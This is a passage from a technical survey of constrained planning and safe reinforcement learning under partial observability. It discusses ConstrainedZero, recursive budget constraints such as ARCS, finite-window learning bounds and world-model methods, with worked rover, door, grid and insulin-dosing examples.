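During the search, the planner combines the immediate risk p with the network's prediction p′ using the same formula as RAO∗, optionally multiplying the second term by a discount. But the network predicts p′ from the ordinary belief, which doesn't account for the fact that no failure has happened so far. Moss and colleagues explicitly assume that present and future failures are independent. In the two-door example, a perfectly trained network would predict 0.5 for the second push, giving a total risk of 0.75 instead of 1. The planner would therefore underestimate the risk of a plan whose possible failures are mutually exclusive.

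Sometimes no available action has an estimated risk below the target Δ₀, so each belief in the tree has its own threshold for the risk of allowed actions, which the planner adjusts by a form of conformal calibration. If the latest estimate is above the threshold, the planner raises the threshold by η(1 − Δ₀), and otherwise lowers it by ηΔ₀, where η is a step size. With a target of 1%, one increase is as large as 99 decreases. The planner also keeps the threshold between the lowest and highest estimates among the available actions, so at least one action always qualifies. When it selects an action, it uses the target or the adjusted threshold as the limit, whichever is higher. The adjustment can therefore only loosen the limit, and Moss and colleagues accept that the result may deviate from the target.

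The planner was tested on three problems. In LightDark, an agent has to stop at a given point but can see its position clearly only near a distant light. In the second problem, an aircraft has to avoid a collision, and in the third, an operator has to inject carbon dioxide underground without letting it leak. The table gives the share of 100 runs that failed.

| Problem | Target | ConstrainedZero | Fixed threshold | Search without the network |
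|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightDark | 1% | 1% | 66% | 1% |
| Aircraft | 1% | 0% | 3% | 32% |
| Carbon dioxide storage | 5% | 5% | 69% | 100% |

Surprisingly, a threshold that can only loosen made the agent much safer. This is probably because a planner with a fixed threshold scores every action zero when none meets the threshold, so it can't distinguish a slightly risky action from a disastrous one. The network's risk estimates were not enough by themselves, since an agent that looked one step ahead and used only the failure head failed in 80% of LightDark runs.

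On LightDark, ConstrainedZero also balanced return and failures better than a similar planner with a fixed penalty did at any penalty Moss and colleagues tried between 10 and 1,000. But 100 runs are too few to confirm that a planner meets a 1% limit. At 95% confidence, one failure in 100 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 4.7%, and five failures with a rate of up to about 10%.

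## Why would a policy that meets its limit on average knowingly break it?

A limit on expected cost applies to an average over everything that might happen after the start, but the agent acts later, when it knows more. Suppose the robot at the solid door has a limit of 0.025 on its expected number of collisions, and it plans to look once, open the door if the reading is "clear" and otherwise go round. Before the run, the chance of a collision is 0.02, so the plan meets the limit. Once the robot has seen a "clear" reading and is about to open the door, the chance is 0.027, which is above the limit. The two figures are consistent because the robot opens the door in only 74% of runs, and 0.74 × 0.027 ≈ 0.02.

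The excess is larger if the robot can look twice. Under the same limit, the policy with the highest expected reward always opens after two "clear" readings and opens with probability 0.66 after two contradictory readings. After contradictory readings, the robot believes that opening has a 10% chance of hitting someone, which is four times the limit. The policy still satisfies the constrained POMDP because its expected cost over all runs is exactly 0.025.

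### A rover in a cave

In a starker example from Ho and colleagues, a rover can cross a cave through tunnel A or tunnel B. Driving over rocks damages its wheels, which has a cost of 10. The limit on expected cost is 5. Tunnel A is rocky with probability 0.5, and the rover's sensor is right 80% of the time. The readings "rocky" and "not rocky" are therefore equally likely, and driving through A has an expected cost of 8 after "rocky" and 2 after "not rocky".

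*Fast planning under uncertainty with explicit operational and safety guarantees* (2025), a poster from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, gives all the numbers for a simplified rover problem with two decisions and no discounting. The rover can take tunnel B immediately, for a reward of 10 and a cost of 5, or first drive up to tunnel A, which costs nothing and gives it a reading. From there, taking A earns a reward of 12, while turning back to B earns nothing and still costs 5.

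| Policy | Expected reward | Expected cost at the start | Expected cost after "rocky" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive up to A and enter whatever the reading | 12 | 5 | 8 |
| Drive up to A, enter on "not rocky", turn back on "rocky" | 6 | 3.5 | 5 |
| Take B at once | 10 | 5 | (no reading) |

The optimal policy is to enter A whatever the reading. Its expected cost is the average of 8 and 2, which is exactly 5. But in half of all runs the reading is "rocky". The rover then enters A at an expected cost of 8, even though it has incurred no cost so far and could turn back at a cost of 5.

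Ho and colleagues call this behaviour "stochastic self-destruction". In some runs, determined by chance, the agent exceeds the limit to earn more reward even though it could have stayed within it. They attribute the behaviour to how the problem is defined, since any other policy here would be an incorrect solution. Banning randomised policies doesn't help, because the optimal policy in the cave is already deterministic.

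### The rest of an optimal plan may not be optimal

Under Bellman's principle of optimality, the rest of an optimal policy is optimal from any point the policy reaches. Dynamic programming relies on this, because it builds the best plan for many steps out of the best plans for fewer steps. The principle fails in the cave, where the rest of the optimal policy after "rocky" isn't permissible on its own. An agent that started from the belief after "rocky" with a limit of 5 would have to turn back.

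The right choice after "rocky" depends on what the rover would have done after "not rocky". Suppose A cost 3 instead of 2 after "not rocky". Entering A either way would then cost 5.5 on average, so the rover could no longer always enter after "rocky", even though nothing about the "rocky" case has changed. A planner therefore can't solve the two branches separately.

Replanning gives a different policy, which can be worse than either plan. A rover that replans after each reading, with a limit of 5 each time, drives up to A because it expects to earn 12. If the reading is "rocky", it turns back and earns 0. It earns 6 on average, but would have earned 10 by taking B at once. Replanning prevents the violation here, but the rover chose its first move assuming it would carry out a plan that it abandons when the reading is "rocky".

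### The problem also arises when the state is visible

Haviv (1996), in *On constrained Markov decision processes*, had found a similar conflict in an ordinary MDP. In Haviv's example, the expected long-run share of time spent in bad states must not exceed 0.125. With probability one half, the agent ends up in a region where this share is 0.2 whatever it does. Otherwise it reaches a state y, where it can earn either $10 per step or $20 per step with a 0.1 share of its time in bad states. Taking the $20 would give an overall share of 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.15, so the agent must take the $10. An agent that started at y could take the $20, since 0.1 is within the limit. The first agent is too cautious at y because its policy has to compensate for a misfortune that didn't happen. The cave example shows the opposite problem, in which the agent is reckless because of good luck it didn't have.

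Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, replied that the policy is still optimal at y, but for a different limit. The unlucky branch uses up 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 of the 0.125. The remaining 0.025 applies to a branch with probability one half, so the limit at y is 0.05. By the same arithmetic, the "not rocky" branch in the cave uses up 1 of the 5, which leaves a limit of 8 after "rocky". A rover that replanned with this limit would enter A, as originally planned. Adjusting the limit this way makes replanning consistent with the original plan, but it doesn't make that plan safer.

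Chong and colleagues expected that this answer would not satisfy Haviv, and strengthened the objection with their own example. Someone with a small chance of winning the lottery wants to limit how often they are broke. If that chance is below 1 in 11, the optimal policy after a win is to squander the money, because what happens after such an unlikely event hardly affects the average. Similarly, the more rarely a sensor gives a serious warning, the more risk the policy may take after one.

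They connect the problem to time consistency in economics and stochastic programming. In the definition they cite, a decision should not depend on scenarios that the decision-maker already knows can't happen. After "rocky", the rover's choice depends on such a scenario.

Haviv proposed requiring the limit to hold in every run. But half the runs in Haviv's example have a bad share of 0.2 under every policy, so no policy meets that requirement. Chong and colleagues propose applying the limit only to outcomes that the agent's decisions can still affect. Ho and colleagues consider a limit on every run too strict when states are hidden, since the rover may hit rocks even after a "not rocky" reading. *On Bellman's principle of optimality and Reinforcement learning* (2023) extends Haviv's example to problems in which an agent must reach a target while avoiding unsafe states. It still applies the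 limit at the start and recasts the problem as a zero-sum game over the Lagrangian, which a form of value iteration can solve.

### Carrying a budget along with the belief

Ho and colleagues instead change the constraint. In their recursively constrained POMDP, the agent has a budget d, which starts at the limit. After each action a at belief b, the budget becomes

d′ = (d − C(b, a)) / γ

The expected remaining cost must be at most the current budget after every history the policy can produce. The point-based planner of Kim and colleagues uses the same budget as a heuristic, but here it is part of the problem's definition.

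Driving up to A has no cost, so the rover still has a budget of 5 after either reading. It can't enter A after "rocky", because that would cost 8, and the budget left over after "not rocky" can't be used after "rocky". The best remaining policy is to take B at once, which earns 10, so the stricter constraint lowers the rover's expected reward by 2.

The policy now has to choose actions from the pair (b, d) of belief and budget, since two histories can lead to the same belief with different budgets. The pair is sufficient because the next pair depends only on the current one, the action and the observation. Ho and colleagues prove that an optimal policy over these pairs does satisfy Bellman's principle. Value iteration then works as long as its initial values correctly identify the pairs from which no policy can stay within budget.

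The budget falls by the expected cost under the belief, so an agent can compute it without sensing the harm. The robot at the solid door can track its budget even if it can't feel a collision. Methods such as Sauté RL, which *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* describes, also put a remaining budget in the state, but they are designed to stay within it in almost every run and so need the actual costs. The weakness of Ho and colleagues' budget is that it subtracts the cost the agent expected when it acted and never corrects that amount afterward. If the rover enters A after "not rocky" and finds rocks everywhere, its budget has still fallen by only 2.

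With this constraint, the agent never needs to randomise. Suppose an optimal policy randomises between two actions after some history. The two actions lead to different later histories, and each of those must meet its own limit, so a safer action can't compensate for a riskier one. Each action must therefore be admissible on its own, and the agent can take whichever has the higher expected reward. Repeating this argument at every history removes all the randomisation without losing reward.

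This can rule out policies that a limit on the average would allow. In Kim and colleagues' example, where acting immediately costs 1 and the limit is 0.95, the agent can no longer act immediately with probability 0.95, because doing so would take its budget below zero. It has to wait a step, which lowers its expected reward from 0.95 to 0.81.

### The ARCS planner

Ho and colleagues' planner is called ARCS, for Admissibility Recursively Constrained Search. It first computes a fallback policy with an expected cost close to the minimum. It then builds a tree of histories, and at each node it stores the belief, the budget, bounds on the future reward and cost, and the number of steps for which the plan is certain to be admissible. The search repeats three operations:

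- It extends the tree along a new path, choosing at random half the time and otherwise following the actions with the highest possible reward.
- It works back up the path and gives each node the action with the highest guaranteed reward among those whose cost is certain to fit the budget.
- It removes nodes where even the lowest possible cost is over budget, along with actions that are certain to be worse than an admissible alternative.

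The agent follows the fallback policy beyond the edge of the tree, so ARCS has to check that this policy stays within budget forever. If the fallback never costs more than c in one step, its discounted total is at most c/(1 − γ), so a budget of at least that much is sufficient. A remaining cost of zero is also sufficient. For c = 0.1 and γ = 0.95, the required budget is 2. With a budget of 1, this bound guarantees that the fallback stays within budget for only 13 steps, even if it would cost much less than 0.1 on most of them.

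ARCS stops when the plan passes this check everywhere and its reward is within a chosen ε of the upper bound. Ho and colleagues prove that the algorithm is sound, meaning that if it stops, the policy is admissible and its reward is within ε of the best. But it isn't complete, because the check is conservative and the search may go on forever even though an admissible policy exists. If time runs out, ARCS can return its best policy so far, along with the number of steps for which it can guarantee admissibility.

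### How often do ordinary policies overspend?

Ho and colleagues compared ARCS with the column-generation planner of Walraven and Spaan, which limits only the expected cost at the start. They also tested a version that replans at every step with the current belief and budget. The table shows averages over 1,000 simulated runs, or 100 for the replanning version.

| Problem and limit | Planner | Violation rate | Reward | Cost |
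|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cave example, 5 | Column generation | 0.51 | 12.00 | 5.19 |
| | Same, replanning | 0.00 | 6.12 | 3.25 |
| | ARCS | 0.00 | 10.00 | 5.00 |
| Tiger, 3 | Column generation | 0.75 | −1.69 | 3.00 |
| | Same, replanning | 0.14 | −2.98 | 2.93 |
| | ARCS | 0.00 | −5.75 | 2.98 |
| Tunnels, 1 | Column generation | 0.50 | 1.61 | 1.01 |
| | Same, replanning | 0.31 | 1.22 | 0.68 |
| | ARCS | 0.00 | 1.03 | 0.44 |

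A run counts as a violation if the budget d drops below zero. This happens when the agent takes actions whose expected cost, by its own beliefs, exceeds the remaining budget, whether or not the actual damage exceeds the limit. A rover that enters A after "not rocky" and breaks a wheel has committed no violation. ARCS has no violations by construction, since it rejects every plan in which the budget could become negative.

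The violation rate is therefore a poor measure of harm. In the cave example, the column-generation planner and ARCS cause about the same average damage. In the tiger problem, each time the agent listens adds 1 to the cost, and the tiger affects only the reward. A violation means that the agent listened too often, and obeying the limit reduced its reward. Tunnels, a larger version of the cave with three tunnels, is closer to a safety test. The most rewarding tunnel has rocks with probability 0.8. Even after observing rocks, the column-generation policy takes that tunnel about half the time. The ARCS policy never does, and its average cost is less than half that of the column-generation policy.

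Ho and colleagues conclude that self-destruction is intrinsic to ordinary constrained POMDPs. They designed the cave and Tunnels problems to show this effect, so those are weak evidence of how common it is. Better evidence comes from RockSample, a rock-collecting task that other researchers had already used. On three versions of it, the column-generation policy exceeded its limit in 36% to 51% of runs. On the smallest version, replanning raised the rate from 51% to 78% and cut the reward from 10.43 to 1.68, while ARCS earned 6.52 without exceeding the limit.

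ARCS is slower on large problems because it treats the same belief with two different budgets as two separate cases. When Ho and colleagues set the limit so high that it had no effect, ARCS reached a reward of 15.3 in 1,000 seconds on a RockSample problem with 3,201 states, while column generation reached 24.0. On a version with 247,809 states and the usual limit, both planners' policies left without collecting any rocks.

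*Addressing Myopic Constrained POMDP Planning with Recursive Dual Ascent* (Stocco, Chundi and colleagues, 2024) applies the budget recursion to online tree search for larger problems. The original search uses one Lagrange multiplier for the whole tree, while the new one keeps a separate multiplier and remaining budget for every history. A run counts as a violation if its accumulated cost exceeds the limit. In a tiger problem with a limit of 0.9, the violation rate fell from 59% to 27%, but the reward also fell, from −4.83 to −16.17. In LightDark, violations fell from 10% to 2% for almost the same reward. In the carbon storage problem, where the limit is zero, the change made no clear difference. Stocco and colleagues suggest that the method could plan online under recursive constraints, but like the original search, it has no guarantees when planning time is short.

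### When a limit at the start is enough

A limit that applies only at the start, like a randomised policy, is acceptable for costs that offset each other between runs, but not for injuries. Suppose an operator sends out many rovers that share a stock of spare wheels. If every rover enters A whatever its reading, each earns 12 on average and the fleet uses as many wheels as it would by taking B. The recursive constraint would reduce the reward to 10 per rover without saving any wheels.

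Even for such costs, a start-only limit is hard to audit. An inspector who checks the rover after a "rocky" reading finds an expected cost of 8 and a limit of 5. To confirm that the policy meets its limit, the inspector has to work out what the rover would have done after a reading it never received.

The recursive constraint still limits only an expected value, so it doesn't control how bad the worst outcomes are. For applications that need such control, Ho and colleagues suggest applying their recursion to limits on probability or on risk measures. JPL plans to extend the approach to requirements in temporal logic, such as not running out of power before the rover has finished its scientific work and returned to sunlight.

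### Different ways to pass the limit on

Giving every branch the same budget can be too strict if chance makes one branch more dangerous. Suppose turning back to B after "rocky" cost 6 instead of 5. Every option after "rocky" would then exceed the budget of 5, so the rover couldn't drive up to A at all, even though turning back on "rocky" and entering on "not rocky" would cost only 4 on average.

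Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, avoid this by letting the budget depend on what happens next. For MDPs with visible states, they set

d′ = V*(s′) + (d − Q*(s, a)) / γ

where V*(s′) is the lowest expected cost achievable from the new state and Q*(s, a) is the lowest achievable after taking action a in state s. Each branch gets the minimum it needs plus an equal share of what is left over. If we treat the rover's beliefs as states, the modified cave has 5 − 4 = 1 left over, so the budget is 7 after "rocky" and 3 after "not rocky". The rover can turn back at a cost of 6 but still can't enter A at a cost of 8. Brahmanage and Kumar prove that a policy restricted in this way meets the original limit on average. It may be stricter than necessary, though in their grid-world test it earned only slightly less than the exact optimum.

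*From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the remaining budget and the number of steps left to set a maximum cost for each action.

*Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Gan and Mandal, 2026) restarts the limit instead of carrying over what remains of it. After every reachable history, the expected discounted cost from then on must be within a limit set for the current state, regardless of the cost already incurred. The agent may still need memory. In the paper's example, it starts in one of two states with equal probability and moves to a shared third state, where one action gives a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. The limit is 0 in one starting state and 1 everywhere else. A policy that considers only the current state can never take the action, while one that remembers the starting state can take it after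 starting in the other state, for an expected discounted reward of γ/2.

Memory also makes the computation easier. Gan and Mandal prove that even approximating the best memoryless policy is NP-hard. With memory, they can compute a near-optimal policy in polynomial time for a fixed γ, if the designer accepts a small violation of the limits. For each state, their algorithm finds the set of achievable pairs of future reward and cost. The agent then only needs to remember which pair it is aiming for. The algorithm requires a finite list of visible states, so it doesn't apply directly to beliefs.

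In the glass door example, if the limit of 0.05 applies only at the start, the optimal robot opens the door half the time when it sees a person behind it. If the limit restarts in every state, the robot can still open the door 5% of the time in that situation, because the limit averages over its own random choice. Under Ho and colleagues' recursion, it never does, because opening the door would have a cost of 1 and the budget is 0.05.

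## What can be guaranteed when the agent must learn by acting?

Unlike the planners described so far, a reinforcement learning agent may start with neither a model of the world nor a simulator. It has to find out what its actions do by trying them, so it can cause harm before it learns which actions are harmful. When the state is hidden, each trial also gives it less information, and in the worst case the number of trials it needs grows exponentially.

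*Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues, 2026) proved the first bounds on both the lost reward and the excess cost after a finite amount of learning in a constrained POMDP. The bounds hold only if old observations soon stop mattering, and they apply to the average of all the policies tried in training.

### Recent history as a state

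The agent keeps a finite window of its last l actions and last l + 1 observations. Zaccaria and colleagues treat each possible window as one state of an ordinary constrained MDP. The agent always knows its current window, so methods for visible states apply.

Each window also needs a cost for every action. This is the action's average cost under the belief obtained by updating the initial probabilities on the contents of the window alone. This belief ignores everything that happened before the window, which can make a dangerous policy look safe.

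Suppose the robot at the solid door looks until it gets a "clear" reading and then opens the door. It eventually opens the door in every run, so it hits someone in 10% of runs. If the window holds only the latest reading, the robot always opens at a window belief of 0.027, and the model's expected cost is also 0.027. The expected cost rises to 0.046 with two readings in the window and 0.067 with three. Under a limit of 0.05, the policy would pass with a window of one or two readings, although its true cost is 0.10, twice the limit.

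A small error in the estimated values reduces the reward only slightly when there are no constraints, but under a limit it can make a forbidden policy appear allowed, or an allowed one appear forbidden. The best policy in the window model may therefore violate the limit in the true problem.

### Filter stability

To bound the error, Zaccaria and colleagues assume filter stability. Take any two histories h and h′, and let the agent take the same action a and receive the same observation o after both. The two beliefs must then move closer together by at least a fixed factor:

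‖b(h, a, o) − b(h′, a, o)‖ ≤ (1 − κ) ‖b(h) − b(h′)‖

The distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. The rate of forgetting, κ, lies between 0 and 1 (Golowich and colleagues used the same letter for the quality of a sensor). After l steps, the distance between the belief from the window and the belief from the full history is at most (1 − κ)ˡ.

The solid door fails this test because the person never moves, so the early readings still count. After three "occupied" readings the probability of a person is 0.88, and after four it is 0.97. If the next reading is "clear", these probabilities fall to 0.64 and 0.88, and the gap between them grows from 0.09 to 0.24.

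Suppose instead that between looks there is an 80% chance that the space behind the door is reset, with a 10% chance that it then contains a person. Then κ is about one half. If the sensor returned pure noise, κ would rise to 0.8, because no reading could make two beliefs differ more. *Model-Based Learning of Near-Optimal Finite-Window Policies in POMDPs* (2026) identifies noisy observations and a quickly mixing state as two sources of filter stability. It adds that guarantees for finite windows seem hopeless without forgetting, because important information could lie arbitrarily far in the past.

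Golowich and colleagues justified windows by assuming the opposite, that observations are informative. The two results are compatible because theirs concerns the average over observations, while filter stability must hold for every observation. But filter stability excludes some cases that matter for safety. An agent with a short window forgets the evidence for hidden facts that persist, such as a sensor that came loose last week or a person who stays where they are.

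### How long must the window be?

If rewards and costs lie between 0 and 1 per step, the expected discounted reward and cost of any window policy differ between the window model and the true problem by at most

δ(l) = 2(1 − κ)ˡ / (1 − γ)²

The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), appears twice in the bound. A wrong belief distorts the immediate cost by at most 2(1 − κ)ˡ. It also distorts the probabilities of the next observation, and a wrong prediction can shift the estimated future cost by up to 1/(1 − γ). Together, these errors are at most 2(1 − κ)ˡ/(1 − γ) per step. They can recur at every later step, which gives the second factor of 1/(1 − γ).

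The table shows the shortest window for which the bound is at most 0.1, and the number of different windows of that length when there are 5 observations and 4 actions.

| γ | κ | Window length l | Number of windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 11 | 1.0 × 10¹⁵ |
| 0.99 | 0.5 | 18 | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 73 | about 5 × 10⁹⁵ |

The algorithm stores action probabilities for every window, which is infeasible even for the first row. All three rows are worst cases. A shorter window may work well in a particular problem, but the theorem's guarantee would not apply.

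### Tightening the limit

Let d be the limit on expected cost in the true problem. The agent can't check its policy against that problem, but it can apply a stricter limit, d − δ(l), in the window model. Any policy that meets the stricter limit there has an expected cost of at most d in the true problem.

For this, Zaccaria and colleagues assume that at least one policy has a true cost below the limit by a margin ξ. The best window policy may appear to cost δ(l) more than it does, and the tightening lowers the limit by another δ(l), so ξ must exceed 2δ(l). Otherwise, the window model may contain no policy that meets the stricter limit.

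Tightening can also be expensive in reward. Take the first row of the table, where δ(l) is 0.098, and let the margin be 0.5. The best reward in the window model can then fall short of the true optimum by at most

δ + 2δ / ((1 − γ)(ξ − 2δ)) = 6.5

out of a maximum possible return of 10. Three more steps of memory would reduce this to about 0.5, but would multiply the number of windows by 8,000.

### Updating the policy and the multiplier

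The learning algorithm is a version of the Lagrangian method. It starts with a policy that chooses all actions with equal probability and a Lagrange multiplier λ of zero. In each round it estimates Q(g, a), the expected discounted total of reward minus λ times cost after taking action a in window g. It then changes the policy:

π(a | g) ← π(a | g) × exp( η₁ Q(g, a) ), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1

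It adjusts λ as the basic method does, using the policy's estimated cost V_C and the limit in the window model, but also keeps λ below a fixed maximum. In a run of 1,000 rounds, Zaccaria and colleagues used step sizes of η₁ = 0.0526 for the policy and η₂ = 0.0034 for λ. With these step sizes, if one action's value is 1 higher than another's, its odds against the other rise by about 5% per round, and a policy that is 0.5 over the limit raises λ by 0.0017. The policy therefore changes gradually, whereas the simpler version of the method jumps to the best policy for each new value of λ.

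The agent has to estimate Q and V_C from its own runs, so during training it must receive the cost after each action. In one procedure that Zaccaria and colleagues analyse, some error remains however much data the agent collects. The number of steps needed to reduce the rest of the error to a target level grows roughly as the inverse fourth power of that target, so halving it takes about sixteen times as many steps. This result assumes that the agent keeps visiting all the relevant windows, which they have not proved for their algorithm.

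Even with perfect estimates, the bound on excess cost shrinks slowly. In the same example, with a true limit of 0.692 and four actions, the bound is about 359/√K after K rounds. After 10,000 rounds it is 3.6, more than five times the limit, and it falls to 0.1 after about 13 million rounds.

### An average over the policies used in training

The quantity that the theorem bounds is the average excess over the policies π₁ to π_K, with negative averages counted as zero:

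max( 0, average over k of [ V_C(πₖ) − d ] )

The guarantee applies to the average over the K policies, so a policy well below the limit can make up for one well above it. Zaccaria and colleagues state that the result ensures neither that each policy meets the limit nor that the last one performs well. To get the promised average in use, an operator would choose at random before each run from all K policies, including those from early in training. Earlier work proved that the final policy converges in problems with visible states, but this remains unproven for partially observable ones.

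When the agent sees the state and the problem is small enough for tables, it is possible to guarantee the safety of each policy the agent uses. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, with high probability, none of the policies its agent uses while exploring or planning violates the constraints. The agent's first policy follows a fixed baseline with some probability and explores otherwise, so its exploration is limited from the start.

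### What happened on a 7 × 7 grid

Zaccaria and colleagues tested their algorithm on a grid of 49 cells. The agent starts at the middle of the left edge and earns 1 per step once it reaches a goal on the opposite side. Each step in an unsafe cell costs 1. A move goes as intended 70% of the time and is otherwise random. The agent observes one of five labels, such as "edge" or "near hazard", rather than its position, and 10% of the time the label is drawn at random. The discount factor is 0.9 and the limit is 0.692.

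Zaccaria and colleagues used windows of l = 0 to 4. The longest gives about 840,000 states for a world with 49. If κ were 0.5, the error bound at l = 4 would be 12.5, more than the largest possible discounted cost of 10. In fact κ is probably close to zero here, because the agent moves at most one cell at a time and two beliefs concentrated in opposite corners stay almost as far apart after one more step. The proofs also extend to beliefs that converge only over several steps. The researchers did not assume they knew κ, so they did not tighten the limit in the main runs.

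| Window length l | Average reward | Average cost (limit 0.692) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.60 | 1.37 |
| 1 | 1.89 | 1.23 |
| 2 | 2.75 | 1.02 |
| 3 | 3.18 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 3.33 | 0.93 |

These are averages over the policies from 10,000 rounds. Longer windows improved both reward and cost, as the theory predicts, but the cost at l = 4 was still 34% over the limit. The main runs had no estimation error because they computed each policy's value exactly from the window model. When the agent estimated values from its own experience instead, both reward and cost generally got worse. Those estimates used 64 runs of 100 steps per round, or 64 million steps over 10,000 rounds.

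In a separate test with l = 3, tightening the limit in the window model lowered the true cost but also lowered the reward. With the step sizes from the theorem, violations fell further, but the reward rose much more slowly because the policy steps were hundreds of times smaller.

To measure how much hiding the state reduces reward in this grid, Zaccaria and colleagues also computed reference policies with full knowledge of the model.

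| Reference policy | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| State hidden, with the limit | 3.43 | 0.68 |
| State hidden, no limit | 3.90 | 1.30 |
| State visible, with the limit | 4.16 | 0.69 |

Hiding the state lowers the reward by 0.74 and leaves the cost almost the same. With the state hidden, imposing the limit lowers the reward by another 0.47 and roughly halves the cost. The agent that can't see its position is also more cautious, and from some unsafe cells it heads for the edge of the grid instead of the central corridor.

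### Learning a state from camera images

An agent with a camera can't list all its possible observation windows, so researchers train a world model to compress the images into a latent state. *Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (Hogewind, Simão and colleagues, 2022) is an early example of this approach for constrained POMDPs. Its world model predicts the next image, the reward and whether the next step will incur a cost. Two other networks, called critics, estimate future reward and future cost from the latent state, and the policy maximises the estimated reward minus λ times the estimated cost.

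When Hogewind and colleagues used the cost critic to set λ, it was too biased and the agent failed to learn safe policies. They attribute this failure partly to the degree of partial observability. Instead, they adjusted λ using the actual total cost of each training run.

At the standard settings, the agent stayed within a budget of 25 per run in five of six simulated navigation tasks. In the sixth, with a four-legged robot, it went slightly over, and tripling the learning rate of λ improved safety but lowered the reward. On one task, a policy using the latent state earned more reward than one using a short window of images and actions, and both were safe. The latent state was less useful in a task where the robot pushes a box that blocks its camera. The agent stayed within budget but earned little reward, while agents with other sensors did much better.

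Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PIGDreamer*, add privileged information during training, such as the positions of hazards and the robot's velocity. They train one world model on images and a second on the privileged information. The policy uses only the first, while the critics use both. Training also pulls the image-based latent state towards one computed with the privileged information. After training, the agent keeps only the image-based model and the policy.

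They justify this with an asymmetric version of the constrained POMDP, in which the value of a belief is the average of the best values with a visible state:

V(b) = Σ b(s) V*(s)

Huang and colleagues prove that this is never lower than the ordinary value of a belief, but it doesn't follow that asymmetric training gives better policies or that agents without privileged information underestimate risk, as they conclude. At the solid door, with a penalty of 100 for hitting someone and no chance to look, the formula gives 9.4, which is what a robot could earn at the glass door, while a robot that has to act on its belief can earn only 4.

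The claim about risk treats cost as if it were reward, so the proof compares the most harmful policies. Suppose the robot at the two doors must go through one of them. If it can't see the state, its expected cost is 0.5 whichever door it picks. If it can, the most harmful choice has a cost of 1 and the least harmful has a cost of 0. For an agent that tries to avoid harm, hiding the state raises the expected cost from 0 to 0.5, and a correct belief doesn't underestimate it.

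The trained system avoids this problem, since its critics estimate the return of the policy that the agent is actually following. Its results are mixed:

- On five navigation tasks with a cost limit of 2, one set of results gives average costs between 0.93 and 2.01.
- A second set covers four of the same tasks and gives 0.4, 4.2, 6.8 and 12.5, an average of 6.0. Three of the four are over the limit. The older methods in that comparison had costs of 25 to 39, but they were allowed 25.
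- On three harder tasks with simulated walking robots, the average reward was 10.7, against 4.5 for a similar method without privileged information. The average cost was slightly higher, at 4.6 against 4.2.

The evidence is thus stronger for higher reward than for greater safety. When Huang and colleagues removed the alignment of the latent states but kept the privileged critics, most of the improvement disappeared, so the critics, which the theorem was meant to support, contributed little. In a task with moving objects, the privileged information didn't help even when the policy itself received it.

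### Predicting the risk of each action

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability*, don't try to recover the hidden state. From a short window, a network predicts a risk score ρ between 0 and 1 for each available action, meant to capture the danger of a violation in the near future. Several critics also estimate the action's value, and the agent combines the highest and lowest estimates:

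Q = (1 − ρ) Q_highest + ρ Q_lowest

If the critics' estimates range from 4 to 10, an action with a risk of 0.2 scores 8.8. When the critics agree, risk does not change the score. The agent therefore also rejects every action with a risk above 0.25 and, if none is left, takes the least risky one. During training, the reward also includes a penalty on predicted risk.

Liu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the chosen action's true risk is at most the threshold plus a small error. The proof assumes that, with enough data, the predicted risk matches the risk given the full history. A short window of history may omit information needed for this match, as the latest reading alone does at the solid door, and more data can't restore it. Another part of the analysis assumes that the influence of the past decays exponentially, which is similar to filter stability.

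The first test was insulin dosing for simulated patients with diabetes, ten adults and ten adolescents. The agent sees a glucose reading every three minutes, but not meals or the delayed effects of insulin. Its window covers 24 minutes and includes a running estimate of the insulin still active. The table shows the adults' results over 14 days, with a target glucose range of 70 to 180 milligrams per decilitre.

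| Method | Time in range | Time below 70 | Time above 180 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-gated | 82.0% | 4.2% | 13.8% |
| Conventional feedback controller (PID) | 80.4% | 9.7% | 10.0% |
| Reinforcement learning without constraints (PPO) | 77.3% | 2.2% | 20.5% |
| POMDP planner | 74.4% | 11.6% | 14.0% |

The risk-gated agent kept glucose in range for the most time and needed about a tenth of the planner's computing time. But in the theory, a violation means glucose that is too low, and the agent did worse on that measure than the unconstrained learner. For adolescents, the agent again achieved the most time in range, at 71.6%. Their glucose was below 70 for 11.2% of the time, compared with 13.8% under the unconstrained learner and 10.0% under the planner. Results varied widely between patients in every case.

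Liu and colleagues ranked methods by reward per unit of cost in two navigation tasks, and theirs came first. That ratio doesn't show whether an agent met a limit. They scale costs by a budget of 25, and their agent's average costs were 37, about 50% over that budget, and 106, more than four times the budget. Some constrained methods had much lower costs but earned little or no reward.

### Harm during training

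Most of these agents learned to avoid harm by first causing it in a simulator. Hogewind and colleagues' agent takes 60,000 random steps before it starts to learn a policy, and λ rises only after training runs have exceeded the budget. Huang and colleagues train the policy on sequences generated by the world models, but those models need real data, and the reported results come after four million steps in the simulated environment. They claim only that the agent meets its limit at convergence, and neither method bounds the harm done during training.

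Liu and colleagues restrict the agent during training, at least for insulin dosing. A rule-based teacher chooses the early doses, and fixed rules withhold insulin when glucose is clearly low or falling. These measures probably reduce violations, though no theorem bounds the reduction. They also make it harder to tell how much of the result is due to the predicted risk. For navigation, they describe no such teacher, and the risk predictor can't identify dangerous actions until it has been trained on examples.

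An agent can learn from examples supplied by someone else. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) uses a fixed set of records, so the agent does no exploring. But the records must already contain violations, and the method assumes that each observation has the Markov property and includes the distance to the nearest violation. These assumptions about the observations remove most of the difficulty of a hidden state.

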